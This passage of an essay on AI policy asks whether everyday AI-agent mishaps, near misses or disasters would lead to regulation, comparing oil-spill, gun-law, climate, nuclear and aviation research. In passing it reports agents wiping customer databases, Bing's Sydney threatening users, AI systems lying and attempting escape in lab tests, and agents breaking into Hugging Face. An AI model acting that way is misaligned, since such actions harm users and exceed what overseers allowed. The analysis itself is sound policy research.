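However, the result reverses if rarity makes each mishap more newsworthy. If mishaps are ten times rarer but each attracts ten times the attention, average attention is again 120, but it varies much more because it comes in larger lumps. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, attention would be above 150 about 11% of the time, compared with well under 0.1% when mishaps were frequent, so rarer mishaps would make government action more likely.

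The conjecture therefore depends on how *s* changes as mishaps become rarer. In this example, for action to remain as likely as it was with frequent mishaps, each rare mishap would need to attract about seven times as much attention as before. If each attracted only three times as much, the average would be 36, and action would again depend on a very large event.

There are reasons to expect *s* to rise as failures become rarer, but it seems unlikely that rarity alone would make an everyday mishap seven times as newsworthy when the victim loses an afternoon's work. Journalists report unusual events, and the tenth deleted database is less newsworthy than the first. A few frightening events can also draw a lot of attention. DeLeo and colleagues found that congressional attention to avian influenza rose markedly with only a handful of cases. But avian influenza could kill people, while most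 customers can restore a deleted folder from a backup.

How much attention an event gets also depends on who is harmed. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a conference panel in Dublin about the shocks that might lead to AI regulation. Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at Oxford University, said society has very low tolerance for harm to children and expected further incidents involving them to lead to more regulation. Simon MacDougall of the software company ZoomInfo said the biggest event isn't always the one that produces new rules, and that timing, media reaction and the way shocks combine also matter. These are opinions voiced at a conference, but they suggest that a rare failure involving a child could create more pressure for regulation than hundreds of deletions.

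The model ignores, among other things, that mishaps may come in clusters, that other issues compete for the same attention, and that the threshold falls when somebody has a popular bill ready. The length of public memory matters as much as the number of events. If attention lasted four months instead of three, frequent mishaps would keep the average at 160, and the government would act without any unusual event.

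### Will smaller harms come first?

People who work on AI policy discuss some of the same questions when they debate warning shots, usually with more catastrophic events in mind. Many have assumed that AI will cause modest disasters before a terrible one, and that politicians will then accept proposals they now reject. Leicht doubts both assumptions in *Against Wake-Up Calls*.

He argues that safety measures may prevent the modest disasters. Early AI models weren't capable enough to help anyone do much damage. As models become more capable, preventing harm depends on safeguards, which may stop amateurs but not determined, well-resourced groups. The first prominent harm could then come from a group that invested heavily in causing it, and be more severe as a result.

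This applies the worry about rarer mishaps to deliberate misuse, where it is plausible. It fits accidents less well so far, since the agent that wiped PocketOS's database did not have to get past a safeguard against criminals. But accidents could follow a similar pattern as products mature. Separate databases and automatic backups prevent ordinary deletions, so the remaining failures would be those that got past every protection, and these would tend to be worse.

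Leicht also thinks that near misses have almost no political effect. His examples include a test that catches an unreliable model before release, and an agent that tries to order dangerous pathogens from suppliers who become suspicious at the last moment. He writes that advocates can put such cases in a presentation, but very few will make national headlines. If AI's dangers appear mainly as a rising probability of disaster, without a gradual rise in harm, the public will see little until the disaster happens.

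The Replit case partly supports him, since the data narrowly escaped permanent loss and no official is known to have responded. But the customer's post drew a huge audience, so near misses can attract public attention when the story is vivid and backed by screenshots. Even then, they seem less likely to reach the political agenda.

People can also interpret the same near miss in opposite ways, as a narrow escape or as proof that the safeguards worked. The writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation," in a passage quoted in the discussion beneath Elmore (2025), *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*. Gwern's main example is Sydney, the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in 2023 while it threatened users. Because the chatbot couldn't carry out its threats, the episode became a running joke, and Microsoft's engineers treated the threats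 as bugs to patch.

Sydney is a useful test because its behaviour was public and AI was clearly responsible, yet people disagreed about what the behaviour meant. They may also disagree about everyday agent mishaps, since a deleted inbox looks like clumsiness, and most people don't think of clumsiness as a danger sign.

### Would people recognise a warning shot?

Advocates of halting the development of the most capable AI have tried to specify what would make an event work as a warning shot. It must happen early enough for governments to respond, be sudden and shocking, and go beyond what observers already thought possible. The public must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. Somebody must also have a credible policy ready.

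Birkland's definition of a focusing event already covers suddenness and harm. The requirements about blame and the direction of the public's reaction are harder to meet, and an AI-assisted pandemic might meet neither. Investigators still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and they might likewise never establish that AI had helped to create a new pathogen. Frightened governments might also want more AI to develop vaccines. Cyberattacks might increase demand for AI too, because AI companies can respond by selling better defensive tools.

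An agent's own mistakes are easier to trace than covert misuse, because the user usually knows which product was running and the agent often leaves a record of each step. Accidents are therefore more likely to create pressure for regulation, provided the harm is severe enough to attract notice.

The most shocking events aren't always the most technically serious. Cyberattacks cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in 2015 but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and the resulting petrol shortages led the White House to get involved, although the attack had done no physical damage. An agent failure that stopped people from buying petrol or withdrawing cash might therefore have a larger political effect than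 one that destroyed far more data out of public view.

Rarer everyday mishaps would affect these requirements in different ways. A serious failure would be more surprising after years of reliable service, but people who trusted agents might be quicker to treat it as a fluke or to blame the customer who gave the agent too many permissions.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks hoping for a disaster is callous and impractical. She argues that a disaster would usually lead to "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy." She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. Hospitals report the deaths separately, and early explanations include a power cut and a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, most of the public has moved on. People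 worry less about the next similar event because they have heard it before.

Elmore argues that an event works only if people already know what it would mean. They must quickly recognise it as confirming that AI is dangerous, and it must point to something they can do. Her main example of success is the release of ChatGPT, which harmed nobody. Many people had believed that computers couldn't hold a conversation, and could see at once that they were wrong. Elmore left her job in another field because of it. Stefan Torges commented on her essay that ChatGPT also led to a flurry of policymaking, although not much of it lasted.

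If that is right, attention to AI can surge without a disaster, which fits poorly with the claim that governments wait for one. But Elmore's wider theory is hard to test, because whenever an event fails to change minds, she can say that advocates hadn't prepared the public well enough. Her evidence that an event can change minds is mostly her own reaction to ChatGPT, which came after she had spent years thinking about language and computing.

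Her argument also implies that everyday mishaps could have two opposite effects. They could prepare people by showing them repeatedly, and with little harm, that agents ignore instructions and take drastic steps, or they could teach people to regard such behaviour as normal. A decline in mishaps would leave the public less able to understand a large failure if the first effect is stronger, but would help if the second is.

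*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, favours the pessimistic reading. The book argues that humanity should stop trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. AI systems have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the supplement says the world shrugged. The tests were artificial and the systems tried to escape in only a small fraction of them, so people always had a reason to discount the results. Each slightly more competent attempt then seems like old news.

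The supplement's argument concerns systems that might eventually escape human control, and it has no data on how the public reacts to a rising series of failures. Still, it identifies a problem with expecting small signals to build up pressure. They can do so only if people add them together, and people who have grown used to them may consider each new one in isolation.

### Would governments learn the right lesson?

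Even a disaster that everyone blamed on AI could lead to the wrong rules. Leicht compares this with France's Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border. Alarmed by German rearmament in the 1930s, the French built defences against the kind of attack they had seen in the First World War, and in 1940 the German army went round them.

He worries that the first failure to cause a scandal may be a more ordinary one, such as a convincing deepfake, because developers try hardest to prevent the failures they consider most serious. Politicians would then take sides and write laws with deepfakes in mind. When a more serious failure came, they would already have an AI policy and would be less open to another. He suspects there will be only one real opportunity to shape AI regulation, and that whoever happens to be prominent at the time will shape it.

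The theories of attention support the first half of this argument better than the second. Indicator lock would lead officials to regulate whatever had drawn their attention, and a law against database deletions might do nothing about agents that break into other companies' systems. But neither theory implies that an issue gets only one opportunity. Congress made major changes to Social Security in 1939 and again in 1950. Downs expected once-prominent issues to revive from time to time, and to receive more attention on average than issues the public had never discovered. A modest early law could also create an office to investigate later failures.

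The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers two precedents for bad responses. After COVID-19, governments did not ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident was one possible cause of the pandemic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. The Iraq example is more instructive about policy windows because it suggests that a shock helps those who have a plan, whether or not it fits the shock.

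Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, takes a similar view of preparation but is more optimistic about what crises can achieve. It argues that ending the deadlock over international AI rules will probably require a significant disruption. In its analysis, whether a crisis leads to lasting change depends on how people frame the event, whether someone has the legitimate authority to act, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main parties' incentives align.

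Chatham House compares three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and powers to respond. Far-reaching banking reforms followed. COVID-19 was also global, and official counts put deaths at more than seven million, but governments disagreed about its origin and handling, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything. Chatham House concludes that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international machinery.

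Its third case, WannaCry, is the closest to an agent failure. In May 2017 this malicious program locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service, which had to cancel appointments and procedures. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. The attack cost the health service £92 million. The UK afterwards centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but international rules barely changed.

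WannaCry suggests that a moderate failure can lead to reform where a competent body already exists. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new in 2017, but it had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response. Three selected cases can't establish which conditions matter, especially when the analysts already know how each crisis turned out. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that the size of a disaster determines the size of the response, since the pandemic was by far the deadliest of the three and led to much less international reform than the financial crisis.

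If Chatham House is right about institutions, everyday mishaps are useful even without public outrage, because a steady supply of minor failures gives an AI incident office something to investigate and ministers a reason to keep funding it. If mishaps become rare before governments have built such offices, a severe failure could attract enormous attention when nobody is equipped to turn that attention into workable rules.

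### Can governments act without a disaster?

Some people who are equally worried about AI think that governments don't need a catastrophe to act. One version of this argument, made in August 2026, was that public concern had grown very quickly since the start of the year, and that most people who ignored the danger hadn't noticed or understood it. Public statements by experts could correct that, and so could smaller events such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Widespread job losses might also create support for restricting AI without any failure of control.

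According to this argument, AI also differs from the hazards that people usually compare it with. Politicians could wait for the first oil spill or plane crash before acting, because their own lives weren't at stake. If they came to believe that a single AI failure might kill everyone, they would have the same reason to act early as they have against a hostile army. Supporters of this view point to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

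In the simple model, a belief like that would make small events count for far more, but only if they seemed to bear on the larger danger. A break-in by hundreds of agents might qualify, while a deleted holiday album would not. Any decline in everyday mishaps would then matter much less, because politicians would be watching for signs of that danger.

It is hard to persuade politicians to hold the belief in the first place. Many people form their views about risk from vivid experience, which abstract forecasts of extinction don't provide. The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. Early understanding of nuclear weapons led governments to build them. The United States and the Soviet Union endorsed complete disarmament only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and then failed to agree on how to disarm.

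## Statistical studies: do disasters change law, and do small events add up?

The simple model of fading attention depends on how much pressure one severe event creates and whether minor events increase the pressure created by the next one. Nobody has measured either for AI agents, but researchers have studied both in fields with longer records, such as oil spills, gun deaths and storms. Severe events usually prompt politicians to propose something, but their effect on the laws that follow is much less predictable. There is little evidence that small events add up.

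### Who was organised before the disaster

In a 1998 article, Birkland coded congressional testimony after oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes to see whether an event changed which issues dominated the hearings and which groups took part. The four kinds of disaster had different effects, mainly because different people were already organised around each problem.

Almost no one lobbied for measures to prevent hurricane damage, so hearings tended to focus on relief for the places hit. Scientists and engineers wanted earthquake research and safer buildings, and they could use each new earthquake to argue for measures they had already worked out. Oil spills led to conflict between environmental groups and the industry, and pictures of the damage helped the environmentalists. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had mobilised long before any accident, and they argued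 about whether an accident showed that reactors were dangerous or that the safety systems had worked.

Everyday agent mishaps most resemble hurricanes in this respect, because the victims are scattered and no group speaks for people whose databases have been deleted. The debate about catastrophic AI risk is closer to the one about nuclear power, since it has organised sides that would dispute what any large failure meant. If Birkland's explanation is right, deletions could continue for years without producing much of a campaign.

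One weakness of his comparison is that the four policy areas differ in many ways besides organisation. Testimony also depends on whom a committee invites, and holding a hearing takes Congress little effort.

### How representatives voted afterwards

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, applied a stricter test by studying how members of the US House of Representatives voted after five disasters: the toxic landfill at Love Canal in New York State, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

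His data covered 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, picked these votes as important and decided which side was pro-environment. Fifteen of the votes came soon after one of the disasters and concerned the same kind of hazard. Kahn compared each representative's votes on those 15 with the same person's votes on other environmental bills in the same year.

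Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the post-disaster bills. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, a large difference given the usual absence rate of 9.8%.

This is probably because disasters changed who wrote the bills. Sponsors of post-disaster bills took the pro-environment side in 72.7% of all their votes, compared with 56.9% for sponsors of other bills. Among votes up to 1998, the shortfall was 3.3 points, but it shrank to 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once Kahn allowed for the sponsor's voting record. The strongest environmentalists apparently saw an opportunity and asked for more than the average member would accept.

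In the university's 2007 press release, Kahn emphasised that the disasters had made individual members of Congress less likely to support the pro-environment side on the votes in his sample, but had not reduced regulation. The release's title, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, could easily lead readers to conclude that disasters weaken regulation.

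On 29 November 1979, eight months after Three Mile Island, the House voted 254 to 135 against a six-month moratorium on construction permits for new nuclear plants. The same day, it voted 217 to 161 to require the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report to Congress on which reactors complied with specific safety rules. These votes suggest that legislators who won't halt an industry may still agree to a reporting requirement, though one pair of votes doesn't establish a pattern.

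The five disasters also had very different effects. Representatives were 15.1 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on Love Canal bills than on other environmental bills that year, and 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. Love Canal led to Superfund, a federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, on which the Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion by 2000. The programmes that followed the other four were small by comparison.

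Kahn argues that regulation grows least when there are few polluters to regulate, or when fines and bad publicity are enough to make companies change. Fines could not make the owner of an abandoned waste dump behave better, so the government had to take charge of the clean-up. By this reasoning, AI agents are unlikely to prompt a large regulatory programme. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and Replit responded quickly to bad publicity. The argument is much weaker for the businesses that connect agents to their own systems, because there are many of them and most have little public reputation to protect.

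The study's main weakness is that Kahn could not measure how strict each bill was and had to infer it from the sponsor. The League's list also generally leaves out nearly unanimous votes, where disasters may have the most effect. After Three Mile Island, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 for an extra $5 million to train nuclear inspectors, and the League did not include that vote among the year's key votes.

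The Exxon Valdez spill is the best case in the study for the claim that governments wait for a disaster. The House and the Senate had been deadlocked since 1975 over a national plan for oil-spill liability, and some of the plan's backers had predicted that only a catastrophic spill would break the deadlock. After the 1989 spill, the House passed a liability bill 375 to 5.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

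Five disasters are too few to show whether larger events have larger effects. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) studied 169 mass shootings. Their data cover 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from the 50 US state legislatures between 1990 and 2014. They defined a mass shooting as a single incident, unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime, in which someone unlawfully killed at least four people with a gun. At least three of the dead had to be neither relatives nor partners of the killer.

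Their method compares the change in gun bills in a state after a shooting with the change over the same period in other states. This works only if the timing of shootings is more or less random. Of 32 possible predictors, only unemployment was significantly associated with shootings. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random 1,000 times and found no effect.

In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state introduced about 15% more firearm bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number of bills by about 2.3%. An hour of gun-related coverage on the national evening news in the ten days after a shooting was associated with about 13% more bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the effects of deaths and coverage are hard to separate.

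After shootings, the total number of gun laws rose by about 9%, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. Where Democrats controlled it, the numbers of loosening and tightening laws did not change significantly. Overall, shootings did not significantly increase the number of laws that tightened restrictions.

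Luca and colleagues suggest that parties act on issues where their own voters already trust them, and that supporters of gun rights were better organised than supporters of gun control. The year after the killings at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, for instance, Florida passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns in schools. Like Birkland's study, this suggests that a shocking event helps whoever is best prepared for it, and those people may not want stricter rules. A severe agent failure could likewise strengthen whatever AI policy the governing party already favours, including leaving developers alone.

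The one exception was shootings that killed ten or more people, which led to significantly more laws tightening gun control under both parties. This would fit the claim that only a very large disaster produces strict rules, but the finding rests on just 11 cases (each a single state in a single year), so it is weak evidence at most.

The findings about whether laws tightened or loosened gun control are also weaker than those about bills. Two paid coders judged each law from a summary and disagreed 48% of the time, so this part of the analysis uses only 37% of the laws. The method also can't detect a national response to a shooting, because it measures only how the affected state differs from the others.

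### Do small events add up?

The political scientist Kristin O'Donovan argued in 2017 that an accumulation of events can matter more than the rarity of any one of them. If so, Birkland was partly mistaken to make rarity a defining feature of focusing events, and each agent mishap avoided reduces the pressure for rules.

Gun deaths are well suited to studying such an effect because they include both rare, shocking events and frequent killings that receive little attention. In slides on the same research, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra counted 940 people who died in public mass shootings between 1989 and 2014, and 341,112 who died in ordinary gun homicides.

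Small events can provide most of the pressure for legislation even if each one has little effect. Luca and colleagues estimated that it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary homicides to affect the number of gun bills as much as one death in a mass shooting. But ordinary homicides killed about 363 times as many people as mass shootings, so if each death had 1/125 of the effect, ordinary homicides would together have had almost three times as much influence on the number of gun bills.

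The estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. In the version of the model with the most controls, the effect of an ordinary homicide is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it could plausibly be as large as about a fourteenth of the effect of a mass-shooting death. Everyday killings may therefore have had no influence on legislators, or far more influence in total than mass shootings did.

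A more basic problem for this purpose is that the method compares each state with itself over time, so it detects only the effect of *changes* in the homicide rate. If a state had many killings every year, and these kept gun policy permanently on the agenda, the model would treat the extra bills as part of that state's normal level and attribute none of them to the killings. The conjecture about agents concerns this kind of steady background of failures. Researchers could test the effect directly by checking whether a mass shooting prompts more bills in places where everyday killings have been common, and could one day do the same for agent failures.

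Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* describes a study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States between March 2012 and June 2017, including floods, wildfires and tornadoes. The researchers looked for combinations of conditions, or "recipes", that led local governments to adopt policies aimed at future risks. They found two, and both required a high-impact event, meaning one with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration. One recipe also required a Democratic-leaning community.

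This is evidence against the idea that a minor event can change policy by itself. It is weaker evidence on whether small events add up, because a deadly flood might have led to new policy only in towns where smaller floods had already worried people. With only 15 cases, one town that didn't fit the pattern could also change the result.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries over eight years to see whether those with more natural disasters, or worse ones, made greater improvements in their policies for reducing disaster risk. They measured severity by deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected, and allowed for national income, the type of hazard and how good each country's policies were at the start. Neither frequency nor severity was generally associated with improvement.

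That is the broadest evidence available here, and it counts against both halves of the argument about agents, because neither frequent nor severe events led to better policy. But an average across 85 countries can hide opposite responses, as the American gun laws show. If disasters spurred reform in some countries and drained the budgets of others, the two effects could cancel out. Eight years may also be too short for pressure to build up, given that the deadlock over American oil-spill liability lasted 14 years.

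Some evidence points the other way. A 2014 study by Herrnstadt and Muehlegger found that unusual local weather, a much weaker signal than a disaster, led people to search for climate change more often and made members of Congress more likely to vote for environmental measures. So a small signal can affect votes while it is fresh, but a brief response is different from pressure that accumulates.

### Rising concern and fewer laws

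*Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) reviews Herrnstadt and Muehlegger's result along with many others. Most of the studies find that climate disasters increase public concern, but far fewer find that governments then do more to prevent climate change. One of the reviewed studies, on European party communications, found that Green parties responded briefly to severe weather, while mainstream parties did not increase their attention to the environment.

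Galanis and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain the gap. In the model, a country's output is

output = *A* × *K* × (1 − *δ*)

in a year with a disaster, where *K* is its capital, *A* is how productive that capital is, and *δ* is the share of output that the disaster destroys. If the country would normally produce 100 units and *δ* is 0.2, it produces 80. The government must divide what it has between rebuilding and mitigation, which in this case means reducing the chance of future disasters.

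A disaster affects mitigation in two opposite ways. Having just seen one, voters overestimate the chance of another and value mitigation more highly. But the country is also poorer and has more to repair, so money and officials' time are harder to spare. If the shortage outweighs the extra concern, the government does less to prevent the next disaster just when voters are most worried about it. The shortfall can last for years after the worry fades, because capital takes longer to rebuild.

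A more severe disaster doesn't guarantee a stronger response. It gives voters more to lose next time, which makes mitigation more valuable, but it also leaves less money to spend on it. Voters may also value a small reduction in risk less once they think a disaster is very likely.

The basic model assumes that mild and severe disasters increase people's expectation of another disaster by the same amount. This seems doubtful for events unrelated to climate. Mass shootings with more victims attracted much more news coverage and more bills, so severity probably affects how threatened people feel. If so, very severe events should produce more action than the model predicts.

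To illustrate the theory, Galanis and colleagues examined 1990, when eight major storms hit Western Europe. In Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the number of climate-related disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the country's own average. Over the following decade, these four countries passed fewer mitigation laws than the 12 countries below that threshold, and the difference became statistically significant, at the lenient 10% level, three years after the storms. Across the region, countries where the storms did more damage relative to GDP tended to have larger increases in public concern about global warming between 1989 and 1991.

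This comparison is weak evidence. Neither group passed any mitigation laws in the 1980s, so their matching earlier trends don't show whether they would have moved together in the 1990s without the storms. The comparison countries had storms too, since they only had to stay below the cut-off. And a count of laws treats a minor measure the same as a carbon tax, which Finland and Denmark were among the first countries to introduce, in 1990 and 1992.

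The result rests on only 16 countries, and the paper describes it as an illustration that "motivates, rather than tests, the theoretical model". The abstract of an earlier version, *Defocusing disasters* (2026), was less cautious and called the storms a natural experiment.

For AI, the theory is more useful as a warning about officials' time than about money. Even a serious agent failure is unlikely to destroy a noticeable share of national output. But the model also includes shortages of administrative effort and political attention. The few officials who understand agents would probably spend the months after a major failure restoring services and helping victims, which would leave them little time to write rules for the next one.

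### Limits on what these studies can show

All these studies include few large events. Kahn studied five disasters, the windstorm comparison includes four badly hit countries, and even the gun study includes only 11 cases with ten or more deaths. The claim that governments wait for one large disaster is about the most extreme events, for which there is the least data.

Some researchers also chose events because they had attracted attention. Kahn's five were national media sensations, and he notes that a 1986 chemical spill in Basel killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine but got relatively little coverage. A sample of famous disasters can't show how often disasters go unnoticed, so it tends to exaggerate how much they matter to politics. The 85-country study did not select disasters for fame, which may be one reason it found no general effect.

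Results also depend on whether a study counts bills or laws. The data contain only about 16% as many gun laws as gun bills, and a 15% rise in bills did not lead to a clear rise in laws. Counting AI bills would probably overestimate the response to an agent failure, and would not show much about whether the bills restricted or protected developers.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to software. Oil spills are a closer comparison than storms because people can blame someone for a spill, as they can blame the developer of a failed agent. American parties had settled positions on guns long before most of the shootings in the study. Positions on agents are newer, so a shock might shape them more.

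The most important difference may be in how people group events. A street killing and a massacre are both plainly gun deaths, so one could add to public concern about the other. People outside the field may not see a deleted holiday album and a break-in by hundreds of agents as the same problem. If they don't, frequent deletions would add nothing to the pressure that follows a break-in, and stopping them would make little political difference.

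## Industry histories: nuclear power, airlines and robotaxis

The public may not connect small failures with large ones, but companies and regulators can pay specialists to do so. Nuclear power, airlines and robotaxis rarely cause visible harm, and in each industry somebody collects reports of lesser failures. Their histories show whether new rules came only after a disaster, and whether anybody acted on the lesser failures before then.

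### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulation began before any commercial reactor had an accident. The US Congress set up a licensing system for private reactors in 1954, when the country had no commercial nuclear plant. The bombing of Hiroshima had already convinced people that nuclear energy was dangerous. Later accidents changed how companies ran their reactors and what obligations governments had to one another.

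On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Option Space, a newsletter that reviewed historical "warning shots" for lessons about AI, describes the release of radiation as negligible and reports no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. After the accident, a presidential commission prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training and emergency planning.

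In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but they noticed the valve in about 20 minutes and the reactor survived. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its other customers. The company had the right diagnosis, but nobody was responsible for making sure that other plants heard it. The warning had still not gone out 18 months later, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with the same kind of valve.

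In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its staff write operating standards, inspect plants and track their performance. Managers see how their plant compares with the others, which puts pressure on the weaker ones. INPO also reviews events at individual plants and sends the lessons to the rest. It keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so this work attracts little public interest and doesn't depend on it.

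Nuclear companies had a strong financial reason to watch one another. Public support for nuclear power fell, companies cancelled many planned reactors in the early 1980s, and the regulator approved no new ones until 2012. High costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed, but every company could see that one badly run plant might damage the whole industry. It is unclear whether AI developers are in the same position, because after a bad agent failure customers might lose faith in all agents or might switch to a competitor's.

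### What differed after Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl accident led governments to agree on two binding conventions within five months. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government admitted it only under Swedish pressure, after workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation two days later. One convention requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries will help each other afterwards.

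Fukushima received the same top severity rating in 2011, but the international response was an action plan with no legal force. The table draws on The Option Space's account for the first two accidents and the international results.

| Accident | Harm across borders | Main gap it exposed | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Poor training and oversight within one country | Voluntary safety reviews, at the host country's request |
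| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | No duty to warn other countries | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Slight outside Japan | Weak tsunami defences and a regulator too close to the industry | A non-binding action plan |

The Option Space attributes the speed of the international response to Chernobyl to several conditions. The harm crossed borders, its cause was obvious, and Soviet leaders were becoming more open. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and members from both sides of the Cold War, so governments did not first have to agree on where to negotiate.

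The duty to warn already existed when the Fukushima accident happened. The remaining issues were reactor design and the independence of regulators, which governments prefer to decide for themselves. Switzerland proposed adding stricter design requirements to an existing nuclear safety treaty, but the negotiations ended in 2015 with another non-binding declaration. The response within Japan was much stronger. The government replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and the new regulator required old reactors to meet new standards.

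The Chernobyl conventions also required relatively little. They cover what governments do after an accident, and neither requires safer reactors. Concealment was part of the scandal in 1986, and disclosure was the obvious remedy. The votes in Congress after Three Mile Island followed a similar pattern, as a reporting requirement passed on the same day that a construction pause failed.

The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it led American operators to create INPO. Chernobyl happened seven years after Three Mile Island, and when reactor operators around the world then set up their own association, they copied INPO's inspections and performance comparisons. This is only one example, and writers chose it knowing the outcome, but it shows that a moderate failure can have delayed effects that a count of new laws would miss.

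### How airlines came to report near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

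The system offers pilots, controllers and mechanics protection in exchange for reports of unsafe events. They send the reports to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details before adding them to a database. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the person reported it within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no other violation in five years. Reporting a mistake therefore benefits the person who made it, and that benefit doesn't shrink when crashes become rare. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976.

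Other industries separate learning from punishment in similar ways. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine safety-critical industries in the United States. Very few reporting systems serve both purposes, because the two need opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to a regulator if they expect a fine, and a system that never punishes anyone does little for victims. Wei and Heim suggest governments might need separate systems for each purpose. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

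### Sixteen years without a major crash

In February 2009, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded in 2010 with a law that greatly increased the flying experience required of new airline pilots. US airlines then had no major fatal crash for almost 16 years, although accidents killed individual passengers.

Politicians remained interested in aviation safety during those years. In early 2023, several airliners came close to colliding on or near runways. Nobody died, but the FAA held a safety summit that March. In 2024, Congress required cockpit recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two, so that later recording would not erase the evidence of a near miss, and told the FAA to improve runway warning technology. This is a fairly clear case of legislators responding to near misses without a disaster.

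The FAA's legal authority expires every few years, and Congress must pass a bill to renew it. Safety measures that might never have passed alone became part of one of these bills. The same bill also allowed ten more flights a day at Reagan National Airport in Washington, despite objections from senators in neighbouring Virginia and Maryland, who pointed to a near miss on its runways the previous month.

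Other laws passed in the quiet years loosened safety rules. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry equipment called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position every second. A 2018 agreement with the FAA let some military aircraft fly without broadcasting, and Congress put the exemption into that year's defence bill, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

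### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The helicopter was on a training flight and was not broadcasting its position.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, then searched the existing safety records. The table gives the close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport, as reported in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

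| Record | Period | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| The closest of those: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Airline employees' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports |
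| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 of 520 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 of 172,518 |
| NASA's database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
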